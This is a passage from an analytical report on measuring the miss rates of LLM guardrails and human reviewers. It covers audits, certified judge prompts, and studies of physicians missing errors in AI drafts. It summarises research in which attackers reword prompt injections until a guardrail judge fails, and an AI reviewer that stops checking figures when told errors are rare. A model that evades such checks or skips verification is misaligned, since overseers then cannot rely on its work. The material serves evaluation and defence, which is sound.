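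These numbers are far higher than those commonly recommended for test sets. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) suggests 50 to 200 cases for a set that developers run after every change, and at least 100 examples for an early-stage system. A random sample of 100 messages would contain two violations on average, and about one sample in eight would contain none. Commey intends such sets to catch regressions, not to estimate reliability in live use, and calls for larger samples where the risk is higher. A perfect score on a regression set is not evidence of a low miss rate.

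An operator can reach 59 violations sooner by collecting them from complaints and past enforcement cases, or by having staff write them. The result then applies only to violations like those. A check that catches 59 crude promises of profit may still let through "your money will be there when you need it".

### Correcting the flag rate

The brokerage may also want to know how often its model drafts violations. The flag rate is a poor answer, because the check flags 6.7% of messages when only 2% are violations. If the brokerage knows the check's error rates, it can work backwards. Flags come from two sources:

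flag rate = sensitivity × violation rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − violation rate)

In the example, that is 0.90 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.7%. Solving for the violation rate gives:

violation rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 ÷ 0.85, or 2%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for chance error in both the traffic sample and the labelled calibration set.

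The second source matters a lot when violations are rare. If the brokerage estimated specificity at 94% instead of 95%, the corrected violation rate would fall from 2% to 0.8%. At 93%, it would be negative, which is impossible. At 96%, it would rise to 3.1%. Estimating specificity to within one point takes about 1,800 labelled acceptable messages. An error in sensitivity matters much less: an estimate of 85% instead of 90% would raise the corrected rate only from 2% to 2.1%.

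*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where an LLM labels a sample of content every day. If one item in a thousand violates a policy, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags wrong. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate and applies the formula when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the brokerage example, the false-alarm rate is three quarters of the measured rate (5% against 6.7%), so the brokerage would have to apply the formula.

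Estimating the violation rate requires different labels from estimating the miss rate. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten cases of each kind first, then choosing the remaining cases to reduce uncertainty the most. For the brokerage's violation rate, nearly all of the remaining cases should be acceptable messages, because most flags are false blocks. But those labels would provide almost no information about the check's miss rate, which can be measured only on violations.

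### Labelling only what the check flagged

Reviewers at many operators see only the messages that the check escalated or blocked. In the example, they would label all 670 flagged messages and find 180 violations and 490 false blocks. They would not see the 20 false passes. If the brokerage calculated sensitivity from these labels, it would get 180 out of 180, or 100%.

Every correction based on these labels would also make the check more lenient, because the only errors reviewers could find would be false blocks. Nobody would be counting false passes, so they could rise unnoticed while the false-block count fell month by month.

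Medical researchers call this verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with a hypothetical cancer screening programme. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5.

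Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy, and the 5 missed cancers were found among them, so all the patients with normal scans probably have about 50 cancers. Scaling up the 50 detected cancers in the same way, to include patients with abnormal scans who had no biopsy, gives about 67. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

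The correction is fragile when it depends on a handful of missed cases, because one patient's result can change the conclusion about the whole programme. If the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found two cancers, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%, compared with 87% if they had found one and 100% if they had found none.

A reviewer can read a blocked message and decide whether it broke the rubric, but nobody learns how the customer would have responded to it. She might have ignored the promise about her money, asked a follow-up question or invested her savings. Customers can't complain about messages they never received, so if the brokerage predicts harm from past complaints, the types of message it blocks most often may come to look harmless.

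### Random audits

To get the missing labels, the brokerage can draw random samples of both blocked and passed messages and have people label them. For blocked messages, a small audit is enough to measure precision. A random 100 of the 670 blocked messages would contain about 27 violations, which puts precision at 27%, give or take about 9 points. If reviewers find that a blocked message was acceptable, the brokerage can release it and see how the customer responds. It shouldn't release real violations to learn what harm they do.

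Errors among passed messages are much harder to measure. Only 20 of the 9,330 passed messages are violations, so a random audit of 500 would find about one violation on average (500 × 20 ÷ 9,330). The table shows how much the estimate depends on chance, assuming reviewers have also labelled every flagged message correctly.

| Violations found in 500 passes | Chance of this result | Estimated false passes among all 9,330 | Estimated sensitivity |
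|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 38% | 19 | 91% |
| 2 | 20% | 37 | 83% |
| 3 or more | 9% | 56 or more | 76% or less |

The audit would find no violations a third of the time. Even then, by the rule of three, the false-pass rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or about 56 violations among all the passed messages. The brokerage could then claim only that the check's sensitivity was probably at least 76%.

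An audit can find more violations by sampling risky messages more heavily. Suppose 930 of the passed messages scored close to the check's threshold and contain 15 of the 20 violations it missed, while the other 8,400 contain 5. Auditing 350 messages from the first group and 150 from the second would find between five and six violations on average, compared with about one in a random sample of 500. To keep the estimate fair, the brokerage records each message's chance of selection and counts each violation found in the first group as 930 ÷ 350, or about 2.7, violations and each one found in the second as 8,400 ÷ 150, or 56.

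Pinterest's daily sample works on this principle. Dobi and colleagues give more weight to content that many people saw and that a separate model scored as risky, but every item has some chance of being selected. They warn against concentrating the sample too heavily on high scores. In the brokerage's audit, a single unexpected violation in the low-risk group would add 56 to the estimate, and auditing fewer of those messages would make that increase larger.

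An operator can also use a first audit to plan the next. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a pilot audit of 350 AI-labelled LinkedIn records found 62 misses and 8 false positives, so the researchers planned to audit unflagged records next. After they added a rule that used location, the misses fell to 28, and they planned to divide the next round between flagged and unflagged records. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, similarly recommends more human ratings for the types of case where an LLM's ratings are less predictable.

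Audits usually continue for as long as the check is in use, but an ordinary 95% confidence interval is designed for one look at the data. An operator who looks every week and acts on the first alarming or reassuring result will be wrong more than 5% of the time. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents intervals that remain valid however often someone looks. Their validity comes from the random selection of human audits, so in simulations they held even when every LLM judge failed on the same 8% of cases. Better judges only reduced the number of human labels needed.

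### Choosing a prompt with a certified miss rate

A prompt optimiser's highest-scoring version may still miss too many violations. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, published a different approach in November 2026. The operator sets a limit on the miss rate, and the software looks for the prompt that passes the most acceptable cases without exceeding it. The simpler of their two methods, CPS, has five steps:

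1. **Set the limit.** The operator chooses the highest acceptable miss rate and the chance it will tolerate that the certificate is wrong. The experiments used limits of 10%, 20% and 30%, with a 10% chance of error.
2. **Split the labelled cases.** A random 20% go to training, 60% to certification and 20% to a final test.
3. **Write the candidates.** An optimiser writes 20 prompts, each from a different random sample of the training cases. Nobody changes them after this point.
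4. **Calculate a bound for each candidate.** The judge runs each prompt on the violating cases in the certification set. From the number of misses, the software calculates an upper limit on the true miss rate, known as a Clopper–Pearson bound. It is the general form of the calculation that gave 59 cases. Twenty prompts have twenty chances of a lucky result, so each bound may use only a twentieth of the permitted chance of error, or 0.5%.
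5. **Choose.** The software discards every prompt whose bound is above the limit. From the rest, it picks the one that passes the most acceptable certification cases. If none remain, it returns no prompt.

The certificate is "finite-sample", meaning it holds for the number of cases the operator has, not only for very large samples. With a small sample, a prompt's observed miss rate must be well below the limit to pass. One of the datasets had 149 violating cases for certification, and a prompt could miss at most 5 of them (3.4%) to be certified at a 10% limit. If the brokerage compared 20 prompts and wanted 95% confidence in a miss rate below 5%, it would need 117 violations without a miss instead of 59, and finding them would take nearly 6,000 random messages.

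CPS can fail because none of its 20 prompts is good enough. The second method, CRISP, generates new ones. In each of up to 20 rounds, a language model rewrites the best certified prompt to block fewer acceptable cases and the most promising uncertified prompt to catch more violations. The model receives examples only from the training set.

This search could still overfit to the certification set, because each result influences the next prompt. CRISP therefore limits how much information from that set reaches the search. The software first calculates a bound from the training cases and rejects the prompt if the bound is too high. Otherwise, it checks the bound against the certification cases. If they support the bound, the software reports only that to the search. If they don't, it reports a rounded estimate, which uses up part of a fixed allowance. The search stops when the allowance runs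 out.

Jawad and colleagues tested both methods on security tasks. The results below are for instructions hidden in documents, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. All rates come from the final test set.

| Miss-rate limit | CPS: violations missed | CPS: acceptable cases passed | CRISP: violations missed | CRISP: acceptable cases passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 84% | 2% | 58% |
| 20% | 12% | 86% | 11% | 86% |
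| 30% | 25% | 88% | 20% | 86% |

Across two judges, two prompt-injection datasets and three limits, no certified prompt exceeded its limit on the test set. CRISP found a certifiable prompt in all 12 combinations, while CPS found one in 8. But at the 10% limit in the table, CRISP blocked 42% of acceptable cases and CPS blocked 16%.

Jawad and colleagues made 50 new splits of one dataset and ran CRISP on each to check that the result wasn't luck. CRISP certified a prompt on 49 of the splits at the 20% limit and on all 50 at the 30% limit, and every certified prompt stayed within its limit.

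Two further tests screened model outputs, which is closer to what a brokerage's guardrail does. One looked for leaks of confidential instructions and the other for private data. At a 30% limit, the certified prompts missed between 8% and 22% of violations. The unoptimised prompt for private data missed 52%.

None of the tests used financial or medical messages, and the limits are loose for regulated work. A 10% limit would allow 20 false passes among the brokerage's 200 violations. The certificate also sets no limit on false blocks. A prompt that passed 86% of acceptable messages would block about 1,370 of the brokerage's 9,800.

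### What breaks the certificate

The certificate is valid only while future cases come from the same mix as the certification cases. It lapses if the brokerage launches a product, attracts a different kind of customer or switches to a new judge model.

The certificate also covers only one attempt per case. Jawad and colleagues let a simulated attacker reword each attack and try again. With a prompt from one ordinary optimiser, at least one version of the attack got through in 80% of cases within 40 attempts. With the CRISP prompt certified at 10%, at most 7% got through after 100 attempts. However, the test used only 30 attacks, and the certificate does not guarantee that result.

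A brokerage could create the same problem without any attacker. If its system regenerates a blocked draft until one version passes, a violating reply has several chances to get through. If the check had an independent 10% chance of missing each violating draft, the chance of it missing at least one in five would be 41%. The true figure would probably be lower because drafts of the same reply would resemble each other, but the brokerage should still measure misses over the whole process rather than per draft.

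Like the brokerage's frozen test set, the certification set loses its value once an analyst uses its failures to edit the prompt. Testing many prompts on the same set also makes a pass less reliable. A prompt with a true miss rate of 5% has about a 5% chance of passing the 59-case test by luck. If the brokerage tested 20 such prompts with independent errors, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would pass.

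Reusing a judge's measured error rates after changing the model that drafts the messages is risky, because the rates may differ for the new model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured how well two judges could tell right from wrong answers by two models, using sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where 0 is no better than guessing. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Correcting both models' biology results with the same error rates produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. A brokerage that upgrades its drafting model should label a new sample before it reuses the correction formula.

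The calculations so far assume that every label is correct. Suppose 3,000 random messages contain 60 violations, and reviewers label all 60 correctly but also wrongly mark 1% of the 2,940 acceptable messages, about 29, as violations. A perfect check would pass those 29, so it would appear to miss about a third of the 89 labelled violations. Labelling violations as acceptable is more dangerous, because if the check misses the same subtle promises as the reviewers, the test will count those false passes as correct.

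Labels can also go wrong after a reviewer has done the job properly. The import error in Wahi's contract system occurred because the software marked a clause as compliant whenever certain text was missing from the record, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. Another test case required the system to treat a full stop in a standard opening passage as a fatal violation. Wahi eventually found this case useful because no system could legitimately pass it, so a perfect score would reveal a problem.

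### Working with few or no labels

Some operators can't label live messages. A clinic may have promised patients that nobody outside their care team will read their messages, or a vendor's contract may forbid staff from looking at customers' data. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) of Microsoft tested whether, in such cases, a second model could estimate when a guardrail is wrong. They built these estimators from labelled public data. Each reads a text and the guardrail's verdict, then predicts whether the verdict is correct.

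The researchers used 13 safety and security datasets and three guardrails. They held out one dataset at a time to test the estimator on a type of data it hadn't learned from. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard was right on 69% of cases on average. In 83% of cases, the best estimator, GPT-5.4 with ten worked examples in its prompt, correctly judged whether the guardrail was right. The gain over always trusting the verdict was largest for the weakest guardrail, where the best estimator raised accuracy from 58% to 84%.

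With that guardrail, the best estimator improved on blind trust for 11 of the 13 datasets. One of the two exceptions consisted entirely of harmless requests, which matters for a brokerage or clinic because almost all of its traffic is harmless.

Some of the estimators also gave a probability that each verdict was correct. Verdicts with higher probabilities were right more often, so the probabilities were useful for ranking. But even the best-calibrated estimator was off by about 20 percentage points on average, so an operator can't average the probabilities to find out how accurate its guardrail is. Faulkner and colleagues reach the same conclusion and recommend the method for deciding which verdicts to accept and which to review further.

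Even then, the best estimators could accept only 38% to 52% of verdicts while keeping errors among those accepted to 15%. When the researchers replaced the text with a scrambled numerical fingerprint, so that no model could read it either, performance fell sharply. At a 10% error limit, the fingerprint version could accept 14% of the verdicts from one guardrail and less than 2% from the other two.

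Another shortcut is to let LLMs label the test cases instead of people. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, the grammar study, compared seven LLM-based validators with human judges. On the English benchmark, six were worse than a single person at finding faulty items, and the best matched one person but not a panel of three. LLM labels can still save work if people check a random sample of them. Pinterest cut labelling costs by more than 90% this way, but it first required each LLM labeller to match the majority vote of three people closely enough, and it kept checking after launch.

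A ranking like CorrectGuard's could help reviewers find more errors in a small audit by directing them to the passes most likely to be wrong. The operator would still need a random sample of the remaining passes, because the estimator may miss the same errors as the guardrail. A clinic that can't read messages without consent could ask patients to allow an audit. But patients who agree may write about different things from those who refuse, so even a random sample of their messages could miss errors that affect everyone else.

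## Do human reviewers catch the errors that reach them?

Tests on physicians suggest that reviewers miss many of the errors that reach them. In one simulation, 20 doctors missed about two thirds of the errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. The calculations for the 10,000-message example were therefore probably far too optimistic in assuming that anyone who reads a flagged message judges it correctly. The usual explanation for missed errors is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it. But a reviewer can also miss an error because she never looks at the facts that would reveal it, which needs a different remedy.

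### Errors in drafted replies to patients

Biro, Handley and colleagues published the simulation in April 2025 as *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the 20 primary care physicians came from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each read 18 patient messages with AI-generated draft replies and edited the drafts before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

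- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to fix each error. The average physician missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four drafts. Five noticed the problem with the ketoacidosis reply.

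Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent the faulty drafts without changing anything. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four must have edited the draft and left the error in. An operator that treats edits as proof of careful review would count those cases as successes. Of the physicians, 90% found the drafts trustworthy and 75% considered them safe to use.

The study had no group of physicians who answered without a draft, so it can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis on their own. It was also small, and four errors are too few to show which kinds are hardest to catch.

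Clinicians seem more critical of drafts in live use, judging by the low uptake and frequent edits reported in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. They also spent more time reading when they had access to drafts, according to a study of 10,679 replies described in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, while replying time stayed the same and replies got longer. At NYU, drafts cut response times by 7%, or about 20 seconds, but TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* notes that reviewing and editing might offset the gain. These figures measure effort, and the simulation shows that a physician can put effort into a draft without finding its error.

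Much of that effort may go into rewriting. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated the editing burden by comparing models' drafts with clinicians' replies to the same messages, which came from a rural US hospital network. They counted what a clinician would have to add or delete to turn the draft into the reply. The best drafts would have reduced editing by 25–26%, and another clinician's reply by 24%, so much of the burden comes from differences between clinicians rather than faults in the models.

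A language model made these comparisons and agreed with expert annotators 96% of the time. No clinician edited the drafts, and nobody measured time. The hospital network had not adopted the models for live messages, although Dartmouth's own account, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, describes the study as covering a portal that uses AI to draft replies.

Differences between clinicians' and models' replies in the study may help explain why physicians miss errors. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medication in 30%. For three small open models, prompted without extra guidance, the figures were 2% and 5%. Yet 89% of the models' replies included a medical assessment, compared with 34% of the clinicians'. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug wrote about constant nausea. The model's draft suggested that the medication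 might require a change in diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

A reviewer can check a wrong dose against the chart, but when a draft leaves out a necessary question, there is no text to check. The blood clot and ketoacidosis errors were largely omissions of this kind, and the ibuprofen reply that never mentions warfarin is another.

### Is automation to blame?

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in mid-2025. They gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. The physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, which included how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician could consult GPT-4o's suggestions, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the suggestions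 for three cases. About 70% of each group consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The group with error-free suggestions averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with flawed suggestions averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

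These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound suggestions. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about 23 points.

According to a published reply, the trial shows the effect of wrong information in general, not of automation. No group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook, so the trial can't show that physicians trusted them more because they came from software. Because no group worked without suggestions, the 14-point difference also combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help the other group got from right ones.

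The help may have been small. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews another randomised trial, in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians left a lot of good advice unused. If physicians gain little from a model's right suggestions and lose more from its wrong ones, the model's high accuracy is a poor guide to how well the two will perform together.

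Other experiments come closer to the definition of automation bias because the evidence against the software was available. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports experiments in which an AI incorrectly sorted patients into two groups. The treatment worked equally well for both groups in the first experiment and for neither in the second. The physicians saw information that contradicted the AI but did not use it to override the classification. In the second experiment, they also didn't notice that the treatment was useless. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which wrong AI suggestions misled mammogram readers at every level of experience.

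A real-world trial found less cause for concern. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment with notes by doctors who hadn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the assessments. However, the comparison doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors caught.

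Sánchez considers the size and duration of the harm unsettled, because each finding comes from a single study or a weak design. For an operator, the dispute over automation matters more for choosing a remedy than for estimating the risk. If physicians trust software too much, warnings about AI might be enough. If any plausible wrong statement misleads them, whatever its source, they need an independent source of facts, such as the patient's medication list displayed next to the draft.

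### When reviewers stop looking

A reviewer who believes errors are rare has a reason to check less. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) tested this in October 2026 by controlling what reviewers knew about the error rate. The reviewers were AI models, not people.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short briefs, each containing nine figures from three companies' quarterly reports. It could look up the original figures one at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes of lost time and an error that reached the client counted as 10 hours. Checking all nine figures would therefore take 27 minutes, which saves time on average only if more than 4.5% of briefs (27 ÷ 600) contain an error.

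Lijo put a wrong figure into 12 of 40 briefs, a rate of 30%. When the instructions stated the true rate, the reviewer looked something up in every brief and caught all 12 errors. When they stated a rate of 3%, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 briefs and let 9 errors through.

Adding a warning to treat the 3% figure as unverified hardly helped, and seven of the 12 errors got through. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model noted that the figure was unverified but did not look anything up.

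Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error, so all of the misses came from not looking. By the arithmetic in its instructions, not looking was the right decision, because 3% is below 4.5%. The problem was the false error rate. People don't usually work from an explicit formula like this, so the experiment can't predict how much less a physician or compliance officer would check.

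People show signs of something similar. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites a study of recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel", in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but performed worse than inexperienced ones with higher-quality AI. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians in their study may also have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, a brokerage's reviewers could catch a smaller share of the remaining violations after it upgrades its drafting model.

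### Reviewers in finance

A search found no comparable test of financial compliance reviewers. FINRA's non-compliance rates for principal-approved material show that principals miss some violations, but not how many they catch.

The most closely related large experiment concerns lending and hiring. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants chose between applicants in 12 pairs and were paid according to how one of the applicants they chose performed. Some worked alone, some had recommendations from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others had recommendations from an AI that used both.

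The researchers told participants in the last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate, but these participants were still as likely to follow it as others were to follow the fair AI. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation. A compliance reviewer could face a similar conflict over a reply that would please a customer and bring in business. But choosing a borrower is a different task from spotting an implied guarantee, so the experiment doesn't provide a miss rate for the brokerage.

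Two smaller studies involved people whose work is closer to compliance review. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) tested a tool that looks for companies exaggerating their use of AI. Fourteen analysts from two provincial securities regulators reviewed cases, some with only standard tools and some with the tool's evidence reports as well. Those with the reports detected 28.3 percentage points more of the true cases and finished 43% faster, with no significant difference in false alarms. The study didn't test whether analysts would notice when the tool itself was wrong.

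In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six investigators of money laundering rated AI-drafted reports of suspicious activity for accuracy and time saved. They gave the drafts 70% for completeness. Such ratings depend on the investigators noticing the errors. The physicians in the simulation also rated their drafts highly.

### From miss rates to messages sent

In the 10,000-message example, the guardrail flags 180 of the 200 violations along with 490 acceptable messages. Suppose a reviewer reads all 670 flagged messages and releases the ones she considers acceptable. In the table, she is assumed to release all 490 acceptable messages, so her only mistakes are the violations she releases.

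| | Violations sent | Acceptable messages held back |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 200 | 0 |
| Guardrail blocks everything it flags | 20 | 490 |
| Reviewer misses 20% of flagged violations | 20 + 36 = 56 | 0 |
| Reviewer misses 65% of flagged violations | 20 + 117 = 137 | 0 |

With a reviewer who misses 65% of the flagged violations, the guardrail and reviewer together stop fewer than a third of all violations, although the guardrail alone flagged 90% of them. In this arrangement the reviewer releases acceptable messages that the guardrail flagged, but she also lets some violations out, so she doesn't add a layer of protection. That may be a good trade for late settlement notices but a bad one for advice about blood thinners.

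The brokerage could instead have her read all 10,000 messages, which would give her a chance to catch the 20 violations that the guardrail passed. If she missed 20% of violations, 40 would go out instead of 56, and if she missed 65%, 130 would go out instead of 137. But she would have to read another 9,330 messages, of which only one in 467 is a violation, and would probably miss a larger share of the violations.

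Neither miss rate was measured on a brokerage's reviewers. The 20% matches an assumption in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), which simulates checks on US food-aid payments and has reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they review. The 65% is the lowest miss rate for any of the four errors in the physician simulation. Those physicians saw unmarked drafts, whereas the brokerage's reviewer sees a flag indicating that something may be wrong, which should help her. However, 73% of the flags in the example are false, so she may also get used to dismissing them.

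Tests with planted errors have other limits as a guide to daily practice. First, their error rates may not match those in practice. Biro and colleagues put errors in 22% of the drafts, and Qazi and colleagues put them in half of one group's suggestions. The 22% rate is close to the 27% among the brokerage's flagged messages but far above the 2% among all its drafts. In visual search tasks, people miss more targets when targets are rare, so the simulation may understate how often reviewers miss errors when every message needs routine approval.

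Other differences could make the real miss rate lower. The physicians were answering fictitious patients, so their mistakes could not hurt anyone. In a clinic, a physician may know the patient, open the full chart or call them. A pharmacist might catch a misspelled drug name later. In a simulation, we can count how many physicians sent the ketoacidosis reply, but not how many parents would have kept a sick child at home because of it.

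The result also depends on which errors the researchers plant. Lijo's AI reviewer caught 89% of figures copied from the wrong company but only 44–67% of the other kinds of error. Lijo planned to compare planted errors with natural ones, but the drafting model made none in 140 briefs.

An operator can better estimate its own miss rate by having experts re-read a random sample of the messages its reviewers released. The experts shouldn't know what the first reviewer decided. The sample has to be large if violations are rare, and the experts will miss some violations too.

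### Which remedies work?

Confidence cues have the most direct evidence. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, June 2026) reports a randomised trial of them. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked on six cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each suggestion, shown as a number and a traffic light. The rating was the average from three LLMs of different families.

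The group with cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That gain is about half the size of the loss in the team's earlier trial, although the two trials used different models and participants. The physicians saw both cues together, so it's unclear which one helped. Lijo's experiment is a reason to be wary of the benchmark figure, since a high general accuracy rate could also encourage people to check less.

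The case-by-case rating works only if the other models detect the error. If all three make the same mistake as the drafting model, the reviewer sees a green light on a wrong message. The estimators that Faulkner and colleagues tested also produced probabilities too unreliable to take at face value. A brokerage should therefore test its traffic lights on its own labelled messages and, in particular, count how many violations get a green light.

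A cue can also show reviewers where the problem is. The securities analysts found evidence about individual claims more useful than a verdict on a whole document. Besides showing a red light, the brokerage's software could highlight "your money will be there when you need it" and display the rubric line it may break. General training and warnings look weaker. Twenty hours of AI training didn't protect the physicians in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues, and most of the errors in Lijo's experiment remained despite the warning.

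Sánchez describes a much larger trial, in Sweden, that randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard mammogram reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower. The same proportion of healthy women got a correct all-clear in both groups. Having a second radiologist read every scan was therefore not the best use of the radiologists' time. But the trial only compared ways of reading scans, so it can't show how much a second reader would help with drafted text.

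The physician simulation allows a rough estimate of how much a second reader would help. If 13 of 20 physicians missed an error, the chance that two physicians picked at random would both miss it is (13 ÷ 20) × (12 ÷ 19), or 41%. If 15 missed it, the chance is 55%. A second reader would have helped, but about half of the errors would still have gone out. The calculation assumes that the two work separately and that either can stop the message. A second reader who sees the first one's approval might defer to that as well.

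A brokerage could require a second reader only when the first reviewer decides to release a flagged message in a high-risk category. This would add no work for messages that the first reviewer stops.

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the software's verdict is a plausible remedy, but there is less evidence for it. In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2023), 50 US physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, answered questions about the patient's care, and then reconsidered their answers after reading advice from GPT-4. This order lets researchers see when advice turns a right answer into a wrong one. But all the physicians worked in the same order, so the study can't show that judging first catches more errors than reading the advice first. Sánchez also favours forming a view before consulting the software,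 but acknowledges that nobody has shown an effect on patients.

The remedy is awkward to apply to escalated messages because the reviewer knows that the guardrail flagged them. The brokerage could hide the verdict by mixing in an equal number of randomly chosen passed messages, which would also serve as the audit sample it needs to find false passes. But reviewers would have twice as many messages to read, and the share of violations in the queue would fall from 27% to about 14%, which might make them less alert.

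Hiding the guardrail's verdict solves only part of the problem, because the draft itself can also influence the physician. A physician could read the patient's message and note the most dangerous possibility before opening the draft. Doing this for every message would use up much of the time that drafting saves, so it makes more sense for messages about new symptoms or medication.

Unlike the simulations, planted test cases measure a reviewer's performance in her normal queue. A brokerage needs many of them. If a reviewer misses 4 of 20 planted violations, her true miss rate could plausibly be from 6% to 44%. If a team misses 20 of 100, the range is 13% to 29%, so the brokerage can assess the team long before it can judge individuals fairly. It should plant subtle violations from past audits as well as obvious ones, and the software must stop every planted message even if the reviewer approves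 it. Regular planted cases might also keep reviewers alert by making violations less rare.

The time available per message sets a limit on all of these remedies. Lijo uses a model from search theory to describe the relationship. If a reviewer needs an average of κ minutes to find an error that is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes is:

chance of detection = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Lijo's illustrations use an assumed κ of 5 minutes, not a measured one. At that value, a reviewer who spends 2.2 minutes on a message would miss 65% of errors, and one who spends 8 minutes would miss 20%. Reviewing all 670 flagged messages would take about 24 hours at 2.2 minutes each and 90 hours at 8 minutes each. Each extra minute spent on a message also prevents fewer missed errors than the one before.

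Real reviewers don't search at random, and extra time won't help someone who doesn't know the rule. But too little time can lead reviewers to sign off without checking, as critics allege happened at the US health insurer Cigna. A brokerage can estimate how its own miss rate changes with review time by varying the time allowed for planted cases and counting the misses. If it then allows 24 hours for work that needs 90, it has in effect accepted the higher miss rate.

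## Who answers for the labelled cases?

A labeller who marks a bad message as acceptable in the calibration set may teach the guardrail to pass every message like it, whereas a reviewer who approves the same message sends it to one customer. A US brokerage needs a registered principal to approve most retail communications, but no equivalent rule sets a qualification for the labeller.

### How far one label can spread

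Suppose the brokerage's model drafts 10,000 messages a week. As before, 200 are violations, and the guardrail catches 180 of them. A temporary worker labelling old traces marks "your money will be there when you need it" as acceptable because the reply "is friendly and doesn't promise a return". Software like MemAlign then turns that reason into a guideline that allows reassurance about access to savings if the reply promises no return. If a fifth of the violations are of this kind, the guardrail had been catching 36 of them a week. If it now passes them all, that one label will change nearly 1,900 verdicts in a year.

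No principal approved that change. Principals may still catch some of the replies, but each one would look like an isolated mistake. A regression test would reveal the problem only if the test set contained similar replies with correct labels. If the same worker had labelled the test set, the new verdicts might count as improvements.

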